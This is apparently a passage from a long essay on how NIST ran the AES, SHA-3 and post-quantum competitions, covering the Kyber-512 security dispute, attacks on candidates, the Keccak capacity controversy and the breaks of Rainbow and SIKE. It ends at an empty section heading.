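Designers of lattice schemes can shrink the lattice, which is a regular grid of points. Anyone who could find unusually short steps between points in a grid of several hundred dimensions could break Kyber. The Darmstadt Lattice Challenge publishes smaller grids for people to practise on. *Sieving with Streaming Memory Access*, by Zhao, Ding and Yang, reports solving a 183-dimensional challenge in 30 days on a server with 112 processor cores. It also lists records up to 186 dimensions, which took four graphics processors 50 days. An attack on Kyber-512, the smallest version,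 would need roughly 400 dimensions. At the usual growth rate, that would take about 2^64 times as much arithmetic as the 183-dimensional challenge, so the records test the theory only on much easier problems.

The practice problem must also resemble the real one. According to *Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (2024), the Darmstadt challenge omits features of the standardised schemes, including their small secret values and the extra algebraic structure that makes them efficient. Designers can avoid this by publishing a small version of their own scheme, as the designers of the signature candidate HAWK did. An AI model attacked that version in 2026.

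### Does Kyber-512 meet category 1?

The best known attacks on Kyber use a method called sieving. The attacker fills a memory with lattice vectors and looks for pairs that combine into a shorter one. These shorter vectors replace the longest in the list, and the process repeats. For Kyber-512 the list would take up roughly 2^97 bits, and much of the dispute is about how much work it takes to fetch data from a memory of that size.

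If we count only gates and ignore memory access, Kyber-512 is close to the AES-128 threshold of 2^143 gates. Its designers estimated that an attack would take about 2^151 gates, within a range from 2^135.5 to 2^165.5, according to *Improved Dual Lattice Attack*, a mailing-list discussion. In April 2022 MATZOV, an Israeli military encryption unit, published an improved attack that it estimated would take 2^137 gates, 64 times fewer than the threshold.

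NIST had anticipated this difficulty. Almost three years after submissions closed, Perlner (2020) was asked which lattice schemes met category 1 and answered, in *Update on category 1 security*, "we aren't sure yet". He compared three ways of accounting for memory when estimating the difficulty of an attack. He thought that the model that treats memory as unlimited and freely accessible nearly always underestimated the difficulty of attacks that use a lot of memory, while another model nearly always overestimated it. Bernstein replied that NIST still lacked "clear, stable definitions of the metrics".

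In November 2022 Moody announced that NIST would keep Kyber-512. He accepted that it might fall a few bits short by gate count, but argued that memory access would more than make up the shortfall. Perlner gave the calculation a week later. The teams behind two rival lattice schemes, NTRU and NTRU Prime, had published estimates suggesting that memory access added between 20 and 40 bits, and Kyber-512 needed only six to close the gap. If every uncertainty in the gate count favoured the attacker, Kyber-512 would lose another 16 bits and need 22. He called NIST's view "basically just our considered opinion", based on public information.

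Bernstein, a co-author of NTRU Prime, complained that Perlner's calculation multiplied where it should have added. Bernstein (2023) illustrated this with a hypothetical attack of 2^95 iterations, each needing 2^25 operations for computation and the equivalent of 2^35 operations for memory. Adding these gives barely more than 2^35 per iteration, or about 2^130 for the whole attack. Multiplying them instead gives a total of 2^155, which makes a scheme that should fail appear to pass.

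Bernstein (2023), in *Kyber security level?*, then applied the argument to Kyber-512, using the attacks known in 2020. A simple estimate gives 2^118 iterations. The designers' total of 2^151 gates implies about 2^33 gates of computing per iteration, and he put memory access at about 2^36. The two methods give very different totals:

- Added: 2^118 × (2^33 + 2^36) ≈ 2^154
- Multiplied, with NIST's 40 bits for memory: 2^151 × 2^40 = 2^191

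Perlner replied that the figure of 2^118 leaves out both the computing within each iteration and other work, such as running the whole sieve many times. An attacker who runs a sieve a hundred times has to repeat its memory accesses a hundred times, so that part of the missing 2^33 does multiply the work of accessing memory. Christopher Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, agreed and called the accusation of an elementary mistake "categorically incorrect".

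The answer depends on what the factor of 2^33 contains. Bernstein is right to add to the extent that it is arithmetic on data already fetched, but NIST is right to multiply to the extent that it is repetition. NIST had the stronger argument about the repeated sieves, though Perlner admitted that other parts were "less straightforward" to carry over. He also said that NIST did not regard 2^191 as an accurate estimate and that NTRU Prime had probably set its figure for memory access too high. NIST's conclusion needed only six bits, so it could still hold even if the 40 was far off.

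Two months later Bernstein (2023), in *Structure of memory access in sieving*, challenged NIST's description of the memory access as "apparently unstructured". John Schanck, who had worked on both Kyber and NTRU, answered with estimates for one part of the attack under different arrangements of the same total memory:

| Processors | Memory per processor | Cost of moving data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^97 bits | 2^133 |
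| 2^17 | 2^80 bits | 2^137 |
| 2^37 | 2^60 bits | 2^142 |
| 2^57 | 2^40 bits | 2^148 |
| 2^77 | 2^20 bits | 2^153 |
| 2^97 | 1 bit | 2^159 |

The threshold of 2^143 falls in the middle of the table. Schanck did not think his figures showed that Kyber-512 was weaker than AES-128. The figures leave out computation, and a different algorithm would probably do better in the last two or three rows. But the assumed machine layout alone changes the result by 26 bits, more than four times the disputed shortfall.

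Estimates of how much memory adds to the difficulty of the attack have since fallen. In a December 2023 document quoted by Zhao and colleagues, NIST put the attack at about 2^147 gates, or 2^160 with memory included. A month later, Jaques (2024), in *Memory adds no cost to lattice sieving*, rearranged the algorithms so that, for large enough lattices, memory adds nothing to the exponent on a three-dimensional computer. At real sizes, Jaques estimated that memory still adds 7 to 23 bits across the versions of Kyber. If we simply add the lowest figure to MATZOV's 2^137, we get 2^144, and Kyber-512 passes by one bit.

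On present evidence Kyber-512 probably does meet category 1, but by much less than NIST suggested in 2022. Attacks continue to improve. *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE* (Ogilvie, 2026) showed that attackers can exploit the algebraic structure that such schemes use for efficiency and that security estimates had usually treated as harmless. An evaluation for CRYPTREC (2026), Japan's programme for assessing cryptography, nevertheless found the margins of all the standardised versions adequate.

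None of this puts anyone's messages at immediate risk. Perlner estimated in 2020 that 2^143 operations would cost about 2^64 dollars. At the same rate, MATZOV's attack would cost about 290 quadrillion dollars, even if memory were free. John Mattsson of Ericsson therefore thought the dispute had no practical importance. He wanted to keep Kyber-512 because its 800-byte keys leave room for other data in a network packet, and suggested that NIST adjust the definition of category 1 if necessary. NIST kept Kyber-512 and left the definition unchanged, but recommended the larger Kyber-768 as the default.

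If an organiser moves the threshold whenever a favoured candidate misses it, no attack can refute the candidate's security claim. Mattsson may well be right about the engineering, but that doesn't solve this problem. Bernstein, whatever the faults of his arithmetic, fairly complained that outsiders could not test NIST's conclusion without first guessing how NIST would factor in an attack's memory use.

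### A checklist for a refutable claim

1. **A fixed object.** Publish one version with every setting filled in and test values to identify it, and say what the claim leaves out. Bernstein notes that Kyber's reference software has needed three sets of emergency patches against attacks that measure its running time. Those attacks did not refute any claim about the specification, but a user could have lost a key to them all the same.

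2. **An attacker model.** State what access the attacker has, how many requests they may make and how many targets they may attack at once. The designers of FrodoKEM, another lattice candidate, made a claim specific enough to lose. Bernstein showed that if people sent 2^40 ciphertexts to one public key of its smallest version, a large but feasible attack could decrypt one of them. The designers relabelled that version for short-lived keys and issued a revised one.

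3. **A cost unit.** List the resources that count, including memory and communication, and set a price for each before submissions arrive. Work out the reference task in the same unit, and give a range where the estimate is uncertain.

4. **A threshold.** Give a number in that unit and a rule for near misses. NIST asked for resources "comparable to or greater than" those of the reference task, so people could still argue about whether 2^137 is comparable to 2^143. Developers of AI safeguards have no agreed number to argue about.

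## Running the evaluation rounds: AES and SHA-3

After a call for submissions sets the terms, NIST has to get skilled people to attack the candidates and decide which to drop when some have drawn many attacks and others none. It does this in evaluation rounds, then publishes its reasons. AES had two rounds and SHA-3 had three.

| | AES | SHA-3 |
|---|---|---|
| **First announcement** | 2 January 1997 | 23 January 2007 |
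| **Call for submissions** | 12 September 1997 | 2 November 2007 |
| **Submissions received** | 21 | 64 |
| **Accepted as candidates** | 15, August 1998 | 51, December 2008 |
| **Left after the first evaluation round** | 5, August 1999 | 14, July 2009 |
| **Left after the second** | Rijndael, October 2000 | 5, December 2010 |
| **Left after the third** | – | Keccak, October 2012 |
| **Standard published** | November 2001 | August 2015 |

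NIST took 37 months from the call to the choice of Rijndael, and 59 months from the call to the choice of Keccak.

### How ten AES candidates fell

The 15 accepted designs came from 12 countries, and their designers presented them at a conference in California in August 1998. During the conference, cryptographers in the audience worked out an attack on MAGENTA, Deutsche Telekom's design.

By the time public comments closed in April 1999, attackers had found serious flaws in four more candidates. LOKI97 fell to an attack using about 2^56 messages, and FROG had weak keys. DEAL was no stronger with a 192-bit key than with a 128-bit key. In HPC, one in every 256 of the 128-bit keys had about a billion equivalents, which are other keys that encrypt every message identically. Nechvatal and colleagues reported in 1999 that NIST had verified the attacks on MAGENTA and LOKI97 and confirmed HPC's equivalent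 keys with statistical tests. These four ciphers and MAGENTA were also among the slowest, so NIST didn't have to weigh their flaws against a real advantage.

NIST dropped five others that had only minor weaknesses or none. CAST-256 and SAFER+ favoured security over speed, but so did Serpent, which had a better overall profile. CRYPTON and E2 resembled Rijndael and Twofish but were slower on most machines and had thinner security margins. DFC was fast only on 64-bit processors. Its designers had proved that it would resist certain kinds of attack, but attackers found differential attacks that fell outside the proof's assumptions. The designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

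Designers could propose small changes between the two evaluation rounds, but NIST refused any that would invalidate most of the existing analysis. It rejected a repaired version of CRYPTON because the repair altered both the S-boxes and the key schedule, the procedure that derives a separate subkey for each cipher round. It let IBM change how MARS generated its subkeys, a change that saved memory and left most of the analysis valid. NIST also counted security repairs against a candidate because it thought one exposed weakness might indicate others. An AI developer who retrains a model halfway through a test faces the same question of how much of the earlier evidence still applies.

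### Why rivals did so much of the attacking

NIST offered no prize for an attack. It relied partly on the designers, who could improve their own chances by eliminating a rival's cipher. Biham, a designer of Serpent, and Ferguson, a designer of Twofish, helped attack MAGENTA. Rijmen, of Rijndael, and Lars Knudsen, of Serpent, attacked LOKI97. Three of Twofish's designers attacked FROG.

The other reward was publication. Academic cryptographers build careers on published attacks, and an attack on a famous candidate was worth publishing even if it broke only a weakened version. For example, Rijmen and three colleagues published an attack on a version of CRYPTON with only six cipher rounds at Fast Software Encryption, one of the field's main conferences. NIST also held its own conferences, where researchers could present their work. It received 28 papers for the second AES conference and 37 for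 the third, and posted them all online several weeks beforehand so that people could come prepared to debate them.

Rivals are biased judges, however. Biham, who co-designed Serpent, proposed the disputed method of estimating, partly by guesswork, how many cipher rounds each candidate needed. By that method, Serpent had the largest security margin of all fifteen candidates, at 88 per cent, and Twofish had only 14 per cent. When the margin was based on the number of cipher rounds that somebody had actually attacked, Twofish and MARS came out ahead with 166 per cent, and Serpent had 113 per cent. NIST published both sets of figures and treated them as rough estimates.

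Attackers also make mistakes. Twofish's designers reported an attack on nine rounds of their own cipher and later explained why it didn't work. Because attackers had to publish their methods, other people could find such errors, and NIST did not have to trust anyone's motives.

Rivalry is also a poor predictor of where attackers will spend their time. They tend to choose simple designs, or ones that resemble something they already know how to attack. NIST received no security analysis of some AES candidates in the first evaluation round, and it is hard to tell whether such candidates were strong or attackers just hadn't studied them.

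### Rijndael and the other finalists

Nobody had an attack on any of the five finalists in full. Nechvatal and colleagues wrote in the final report that judging their security was "largely guesswork, as in the case of any unbroken cryptosystem". The best evidence was how far attackers had got with shortened versions:

| Finalist | Submitted by | Most cipher rounds attacked | Share not attacked | NIST's view of the margin |
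|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MARS** | IBM | 11 of 16 | 31% | High |
| **RC6** | RSA Laboratories | 15 of 20 | 25% | Adequate |
| **Rijndael**, 128-bit key | Daemen and Rijmen | 7 of 10 | 30% | Adequate |
| **Rijndael**, 256-bit key | Daemen and Rijmen | 9 of 14 | 36% | Adequate |
| **Serpent** | Anderson, Biham and Knudsen | 9 of 32 | 72% | High |
| **Twofish** | Schneier and five others | 6 of 16 | 63% | High |

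The figures are not strictly comparable. MARS has 16 keyed cipher rounds and 16 more that use no key. Attackers reached 11 keyed rounds only when the unkeyed rounds were removed, and five when all of them were in place. Twofish's figure is less impressive than it looks because it came from the cipher's own designers, who produced the only attacks NIST knew of on a version with fewer cipher rounds and no other changes.

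Rijndael had drawn more outside work, and its designers had given others a starting point by publishing an attack on it in their submission. Rijndael arranges each 128-bit block as 16 bytes. In each cipher round it replaces every byte using an S-box, shifts the rows, mixes the columns and adds a subkey. The attacker encrypts 256 messages that differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value once. After three cipher rounds, the exclusive-or of the 256 values at any given position is always zero. The fourth cipher round destroys this pattern, but the attacker can guess one byte of the last subkey, undo the final step for that byte and see whether the pattern reappears. A wrong guess passes this test only about once in 256 tries.

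An attacker can break four rounds of the cipher with 512 messages and very little computing. Each additional round makes the attacker guess more of the key, which raises the work to 2^40 steps for five rounds and 2^72 for six. Members of the Twofish team cut the six-round figure to 2^44, which is feasible, and extended the attack to seven rounds. However, the seven-round attack takes 2^120 operations and requires the encryptions of 511 of every 512 possible messages, with which an attacker could already decrypt almost any message by looking it up, without the key.

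Some commenters wanted NIST to add cipher rounds to Rijndael. NIST declined because the commenters disagreed about how many to add, nobody had measured the speed of a version with more rounds, and the designers stood by the original.

If NIST had simply picked the cipher with the largest margin, it would probably have chosen Serpent. Instead it treated adequate security as a threshold. It found that all five passed and that "any of the finalists could serve admirably", and then compared them on everything else. On those grounds Rijndael was well ahead, as three of the studies that NIST reviewed show:

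| Finalist | Working memory on a smart card | Smart-card cycles, unprotected | Smart-card cycles, protected | Speed on a custom chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MARS** | 572 bytes | 9,425 | 73,327 | 225 Mbit/s |
| **RC6** | 156 bytes | 5,964 | 46,282 | 203 Mbit/s |
| **Rijndael** | 66 bytes | 7,086 | 13,867 | 1,950 Mbit/s |
| **Serpent** | 164 bytes | 15,687 | 49,495 | 931 Mbit/s |
| **Twofish** | 90 bytes | 19,274 | 36,694 | 394 Mbit/s |

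A protected card uses masking, which mixes secret data with random values so that a thief can't work out the key by measuring how much power the card draws. RC6 was the fastest on an unprotected card, but masking made it almost eight times slower. Rijndael took only about twice as long with masking as without it.

The people who had attacked the candidates mostly agreed with NIST's choice of Rijndael. At the third conference, in New York in April 2000, attendees filled in a questionnaire on the finalists. Rijndael received 86 favourable answers and 10 unfavourable, Serpent 59 and 7, and Twofish 31 and 21. RC6 and MARS each received more unfavourable answers than favourable ones. Serpent had nearly the same ratio of support to opposition as Rijndael, so the poll was less one-sided than it looks from Rijndael's favourable total alone. NIST did not have to follow the poll, but a winner that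 the losing teams respected was easier to defend.

The same audience voted overwhelmingly, by a show of hands, for a single standard. Supporters of multiple standards had argued that products would already contain another cipher if somebody broke one. Manufacturers replied that customers would then demand every chosen cipher, which would raise costs and expose manufacturers to more patent claims. NIST chose only Rijndael and named no backup. It reasoned that Triple DES would remain available and that nobody could predict which of the other finalists would survive a future breakthrough.

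### SHA-3: 64 designs and too few attackers

A breakthrough against hash functions did come four years later, in August 2004, when the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced collisions in MD5, which was then in wide use. In February 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described an attack on SHA-1, the federal standard, that would find a collision in about 2^69 steps instead of the expected 2^80. *Status Report on the First Round of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition* (Regenscheid, Perlner and colleagues, 2009) gives the SHA-1 attack as the main reason for a new competition. NIST already had a replacement, the SHA-2 family, which nobody had broken. But its design was similar to SHA-1's, and people feared that it would be broken next.

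NIST held two workshops and then modelled the SHA-3 competition on AES. It received 64 submissions, three times as many as for AES, and accepted 51 after checking only that they were complete. It deliberately ignored security at this stage, even when somebody had already published an attack. Less than eight months later, it had cut the field to 14. Several designers made this easier by admitting their submissions were flawed, and NIST thanked them for it.

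There weren't enough cryptanalysts to study all the candidates. Regenscheid and colleagues acknowledged that many of the 14 survivors had received little or no outside analysis. They knew of none for Fugue, and hoped that advancing it would attract some. CubeHash, by contrast, had drawn many attacks because of its very simple design and adjustable settings. Some of the attacks raised questions about it, but NIST considered the attention a strong argument for keeping CubeHash because it seemed to be the best understood candidate.

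NIST managed the shortage in two further ways. It told attackers that an attack requiring very large computing resources might not disqualify a candidate, to keep people studying designs that were "wounded, but not clearly broken". It also kept a variety of designs, so that one new technique was less likely to eliminate most of the candidates. The 14 candidates then had another year of public review before NIST named five finalists (NIST, 2011).

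Chang, Perlner and colleagues (2012), in *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition*, published the finalists' margins together with a judgement of how hard people had tried to reduce them. Hash functions repeat a scrambling step just as ciphers do, so the margin is again the share of cipher rounds that nobody had attacked:

| Hash function | Share not attacked | Could anyone run the best attack? | Depth of analysis |
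|---|---|---|---|
| **BLAKE** | 71% | Yes | High |
| **Grøstl** | 40% | No | Very high |
| **JH** | 38% | No | Low |
| **Keccak** | 79% | Yes | Medium |
| **Skein** | 56% | No | High |
| **SHA-2**, for comparison | 62% | Yes | Medium |

The last column is subjective, as Chang and colleagues admit, but the margins would be misleading without it. Grøstl and JH have almost the same margin, yet Grøstl had withstood the most cryptanalysis of the five finalists and JH the least. Grøstl attracted so much analysis partly because it resembled AES, so attackers could reuse their tools.

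Chang and colleagues also had to decide which attacks to disregard. One could distinguish Keccak's full 24-round permutation from a random one. NIST gave it no weight because it took 2^1579 operations, while brute force against the longest version of the hash takes 2^512.

### What NIST gained from a design unlike SHA-2

By 2012 the feared attack on SHA-2 had not appeared, and Chang and colleagues found that none of the finalists offered "really compelling improvements" over SHA-2. NIST therefore needed a backup more than a replacement, and a backup is most useful if it does not fail for the same reason as the original.

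BLAKE and Skein were fast in software and had been studied in more depth than Keccak. But like SHA-2, they rely on a mix of addition, rotation and exclusive-or for their security, and NIST thought a future technique against SHA-2 would be more likely to work on them too. Keccak doesn't use addition, and it also processed far more data for a given chip area. NIST accepted a newer and somewhat less well understood design in exchange for these advantages.

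Keccak keeps a state of 1,600 bits, divided into the rate and the capacity. It combines each block of the message with the rate, then scrambles the whole state through 24 cipher rounds. After the last block, it reads the hash from the rate. It never combines the message directly with the capacity or outputs any part of the capacity. An attack that ignores the details of the scrambling takes about 2^(*c*/2) steps for a capacity of *c* bits, unless the hash is short enough for brute force to be quicker. A larger capacity gives more security but leaves less room for the message in each block, so hashing takes longer.

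### The dispute over Keccak's capacity

NIST's call had asked for about 2^*n* work to find an input that matches an *n*-bit hash. To meet it, Keccak's designers set the capacity at twice the length of the hash. In August 2013, ten months after Keccak had won, Kelsey presented NIST's plan to reduce it:

| Length of hash | Capacity, submitted and proposed | Work to find an input | Message bits per scrambling |
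|---|---|---|---|
| 224 bits | 448 → 256 | 2^224 → 2^128 | 1,152 → 1,344 |
| 256 bits | 512 → 256 | 2^256 → 2^128 | 1,088 → 1,344 |
| 384 bits | 768 → 512 | 2^384 → 2^256 | 832 → 1,088 |
| 512 bits | 1,024 → 512 | 2^512 → 2^256 | 576 → 1,088 |

Finding a collision would have been as hard as before. The 256-bit version would have processed about 24 per cent more data with each call to the permutation, and the 512-bit version 89 per cent more.

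A few weeks later the Snowden documents pointed to a trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG, and many people began to see the plan as a second attempt to weaken a standard. A commenter on Schneier's *Will Keccak = SHA-3?* (2013) noted that NIST had adopted Rijndael unmodified, and argued that changing Keccak would "betray the process that made the AES standard such a success".

Keccak's designers sided with NIST. In *On 128-bit security* (2013), the Keccak Team argued that 2^128 operations would stay out of reach for decades, whatever the attacker's goal. The capacity had always been adjustable, and the Keccak Team (2013) described NIST's proposal as a subset of the family they had submitted. A message on a cryptography mailing list, *NIST about to weaken SHA3?*, added that NIST's capacities were, if anything, larger than those in the designers' own fastest proposal. Wilcox-OHearn (2013), a co-designer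 of BLAKE2, which descends from Keccak's competitor BLAKE, wrote in *my comment to NIST about reducing capacity in SHA-3* that he saw no secret agenda, though he believed there had been one behind Dual_EC_DRBG.

In November 2013 NIST went back to the submitted capacities for all four hash lengths. It kept the smaller capacities for two additional functions, now called SHAKE128 and SHAKE256, whose output can be any length. Route Fifty's *NIST issues SHA-3 cryptographic hash standard* (2015) reported the final version in August 2015, almost three years after the contest ended.

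NIST was probably right about the engineering. Nobody can perform 2^128 operations, so requiring that an attack take 2^512 makes the longest hash slower for no practical benefit. The mistake was in the call for submissions. According to another mailing-list message, *SHA-3 FIPS-202*, the call was unclear, and Keccak's designers chose the large capacities because they feared disqualification. Every team had designed to the same requirement, and some might have submitted faster designs without it. The call had reserved NIST's right to adjust the winner's number of cipher rounds, but this did not cover lowering the security target. An organiser who finds after the contest that a requirement was excessive has only bad options, because outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible correction from sabotage.

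### The flaw in Keccak's program

Other people copied the designers' reference code into their products. In 2022 Nicky Mouha and Christopher Celi reported a serious flaw in the Keccak designers' code, which by then was part of the programming languages Python and PHP. The flaw had gone unnoticed for more than eleven years, since the version the designers submitted for the final evaluation round in January 2011.

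A program can pass a message to the hash function in pieces. If it passed a short piece and then one of about four gigabytes, the code added two lengths whose total didn't fit in 32 bits, so the result wrapped round to a small value. The code then wrote past the end of the memory reserved for the state, an error called a buffer overflow. Mouha and Celi built a file that could take over a computer just by being hashed. They also used the flaw to find inputs that matched a given hash, which Keccak's design should make infeasible.

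The design was sound throughout. Cryptanalysts had spent years on the mathematics because mathematical attacks led to published papers or eliminated rivals, and few had any reason to look for a wrong number type in the supporting code. The submitted test values did not reveal the error either, because they did not include such a sequence of inputs. Security testers who examine only an AI model's refusals could similarly miss a fault in the software around it.

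### How the two standards have stood

AES is broken by the strict definition, which counts any attack that takes less work than trying every key. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger showed how to find a 128-bit key in about 2^126 steps, a quarter of that work. Nobody could carry out this attack, which is essentially a faster way of trying all the keys. Other published attacks on AES-128, including one that an AI model produced in 2026, still reach only seven of its ten cipher rounds, as they did in 2000.

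In 2000 the Twofish team called some properties of Rijndael's key schedule worrying. They also attacked nine of the 14 rounds of the 256-bit version, assuming that the victim encrypts under many keys related in ways the attacker chooses. In 2009 Alex Biryukov and Khovratovich extended this kind of attack to all 14 rounds, with about 2^99.5 work, by exploiting weaknesses in the key schedule that the Twofish team had criticized. Properly designed systems do not use related keys, so AES-256 remains safe in ordinary use.

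NIST made one clear mistake about Rijndael. Nechvatal and colleagues listed table lookups as "not vulnerable to timing attacks", and counted it in Rijndael's favour that the cipher was easy to protect. But a processor fetches a table entry faster if it has used that entry recently, so the time an encryption takes depends partly on the key. In 2005 Bernstein recovered a complete AES key from a test server by timing its replies. Many processors now have AES instructions that avoid the lookups and remove this leak.

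Nobody has published an attack that threatens the full 24-round Keccak, though since 2012 researchers have found real collisions in some versions reduced to five rounds. SHA-2 has also held up, so most software still uses it, and SHA-3, its backup, has not had to replace it. But NIST now depends on Keccak in another way, because the standardised versions of Kyber and Dilithium use it for all their internal hashing.

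## When candidates fall late: the post-quantum evaluation rounds

At the start of 2022, the post-quantum competition had 15 candidates left, all of which had faced four years of public attack. By the end of July, researchers had completely broken two of them. The AES and SHA-3 finalists have held up well, which suggests that a few years of open attack are enough to sort sound designs from bad ones, but the post-quantum results make it less clear how much years without a break prove.

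### From 82 submissions to five selections

Most of today's public-key cryptography relies on problems, such as factoring, that a large quantum computer could solve quickly. NIST asked for replacements in December 2016. The figures up to 2022 come from *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022).

| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
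| November 2017 | Designers submit 82 candidates |
| December 2017 | NIST accepts 69 |
| January 2019 | 26 remain after the first evaluation round, some of them mergers |
| July 2020 | 7 finalists and 8 alternates remain after the second |
| July 2022 | NIST selects 4 after the third and keeps 4 alternates for a fourth |
| August 2024 | NIST publishes standards for three of the four it selected |
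| March 2025 | NIST adds HQC, one of the four it had kept |

NIST considered the finalists the most likely to be ready for standardisation soon after the third round. Some of the alternates were slow but inspired confidence, others needed more analysis, and NIST kept a few for variety.

NIST posted the submissions in December 2017, and the first attacks arrived within days. Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, count 8 submissions attacked by the end of that month. Some of the early attacks were very fast. One attack on CFPKM ran faster than the designers' own software, and attackers could forge a WalnutDSA signature in under a second. Perlner and two colleagues at NIST could recover a working private key for pqsigRM in seconds.

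These failures resemble those of MAGENTA and LOKI97 in the AES competition. They were somewhat embarrassing for the designers, but nobody had begun to rely on the designs. Rainbow and SIKE are more troubling because they had already passed the stages that were supposed to catch such flaws.

### Rainbow: a weekend on a laptop

Ding and Schmidt proposed the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005, and by 2020 it was one of NIST's three signature finalists. The public key is a list of quadratic equations. The smallest version from the second evaluation round has 64 equations in 96 unknowns, and each unknown can take 16 values. To sign a message, the owner finds values for the unknowns that make the equations produce the message's hash. Anyone can check the signature by putting those values into the equations, but finding such values should be infeasible without the private key. That key includes a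 hidden 32-dimensional space of inputs for which every equation gives zero.

Beullens, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, found a way into the hidden space. If *P* stands for the whole list of equations, the attack works as follows:

1. Pick a random input *x* and form the expression *P*(*x* + *y*) − *P*(*x*) − *P*(*y*). The squared terms cancel, which leaves 64 linear equations in *y*, and linear equations are easy to solve.
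2. Rainbow's structure forces this linear map to send the hidden space into another space of the same dimension. On the hidden space it therefore behaves like a random 32-by-32 matrix. About one such matrix in 15 sends some non-zero vector to zero.
3. If *x* is one of the lucky choices, some hidden vector solves the 64 linear equations as well as the 64 quadratic ones. The linear equations eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns. A known algorithm can then solve what is left in 3 hours and 32 minutes.
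4. If there is no solution, try another *x*. An attacker needs 15.06 attempts on average, or about 53 hours.

An attacker who finds a single hidden vector can remove Rainbow's outer layer. This leaves a smaller scheme of an older type, Oil and Vinegar, with parameters too small to resist an attack that was already known.

The 53-hour attack was on the version of Rainbow from the second evaluation round. Rainbow's designers had since enlarged it slightly, and Beullens estimated that breaking the new version would take about 2^8 times as much work. That is about a year and a half on the same laptop, which is still practical.

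The enlarged version had been in difficulty for some time, as a comparison with NIST's thresholds shows:

| Category | NIST's threshold, in gates | Best attack before | Best attack after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^143 | 2^127 | 2^69 |
| 3 | 2^207 | 2^177 | 2^157 |
| 5 | 2^272 | 2^226 | 2^206 |

Before the weekend attack, Rainbow had missed the threshold by gate count in all three categories. An earlier attack by Beullens, published during the third evaluation round, had cut the security of the smallest version by a factor of 2^20. The designers argued that Rainbow still met NIST's requirements. It may have done so counting memory, as NIST later argued for Kyber-512. But the shrinking margin was a better warning of the weekend attack than the judgment that Rainbow still passed.

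Rainbow's age was a poor guide to its security. Cryptographers attacked it and its predecessors intensively in the early 2000s, but after 2008 the subject seemed settled. Research revived only when Rainbow entered NIST's competition, and new attacks then appeared in both the second and third evaluation rounds. Rainbow's 17 years therefore included about a decade in which progress on attacks stalled and, it seems, few people were trying.

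Larger parameters would have repaired Rainbow, but IBM Research's *Breaking Rainbow takes a weekend on a laptop* points out that they would have made it less efficient than plain Oil and Vinegar. Rainbow's only advantage over that simpler scheme had been efficiency, so there was no reason to repair it.

### SIKE: the helper points

On 5 July 2022, NIST kept four alternates for further study, including SIKE, a key-establishment scheme. Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack on SIKE 25 days later.

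SIKE builds on SIDH, a method David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. It uses elliptic curves and isogenies, which are maps from one curve to another that preserve the addition of points. A long isogeny is a chain of short ones, like a walk from curve to curve. Alice and Bob start from the same public curve. In the smallest standard version, Bob takes a secret walk of 137 steps, with about three directions to choose from at each step, and publishes the curve where the walk ends. Alice does the same with steps of a different size. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's final curve. They arrive at equivalent curves, from which they get a shared secret.

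Alice's directions are defined by two points on the starting curve, so she can't follow them from Bob's curve unless she knows where his walk moves those points. Bob therefore also publishes their new positions, and Alice does the same for the two points that define Bob's directions.

Nobody knows an efficient way to find a walk between two given curves. But SIKE's attackers had more to work with than two curves, because they also had the helper points. Castryck and Decru, in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, used them to check guesses about Bob's walk:

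1. Guess Bob's first step, or first few steps. If the guess is right, the rest of the walk has a known length, and the helper points show what it does to two known points.
2. Construct a second map from the same place. Choose its size so that the sizes of the two maps add up to a power of two.
3. Combine the curves at the ends of the two maps into one two-dimensional object. Take a new walk from there, using the helper points as directions.
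4. See where the new walk ends. If the guess was right, the final object splits into two separate curves. If it was wrong, the object almost certainly doesn't split, because only about ten in every *p* such objects do, and *p* is a number of 434 bits.
5. Keep the correct guess and move on to the next step.

The attack is like opening a combination lock that clicks whenever one dial is right. If the attacker could always guess one step at a time, they would need at most 411 tests to find all 137 steps, each of which has three possible directions. In practice, the second map is easy to construct only for some lengths, so the attacker must sometimes guess several steps together. The best previous general attack took roughly 2^108 operations.

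The splitting rule in the fourth step is a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani published in 1997, 14 years before SIDH existed. It concerns two-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves, which most cryptographers studying SIKE probably had little reason to know about.

Castryck and Decru also supplied a program. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported that it solved a $50,000 challenge from Microsoft, based on a small version of SIKE, in less than five minutes. Better software soon made the attack faster still:

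| Version of SIKE | Category | First program | Improved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIKEp434 | 1 | Less than 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | About 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | About 8 hours | 55 minutes |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | About 20 hours | 3 hours 15 minutes |

All these times are for a single processor core. Moving from category 1 to category 5 is supposed to multiply an attacker's work by about 2^129, but for SIKE it multiplied the work by only 20. Larger keys could not have made SIKE secure, although they could have done so for Rainbow.

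Jao accepted the attack on the day it appeared. In *Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Jao, 2022), he called it "legitimate, and very impressive" and mentioned the possible repair of starting from a random curve of unknown structure. He also warned that attacks only get better. Damien Robert soon showed how to carry out the attack from any starting curve.

There had been some warning. Castryck and Decru (2023) note in slides for *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that other researchers had already attacked versions of SIDH in which Alice's and Bob's settings were badly unbalanced. Those attacks did not work on SIKE's own settings, much as an attack on a few rounds of a cipher does not break the full cipher, but they did suggest where to look.

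The break was also narrower than it first seemed. The attack does not apply to SQIsign, an isogeny-based signature scheme, because SQIsign does not publish such helper points. SIKE's security had depended on a special case of the isogeny problem in which the attacker also gets this extra information, and decades of failure to solve the general problem were weak evidence that the special case was hard.

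### How often do the survivors fail?

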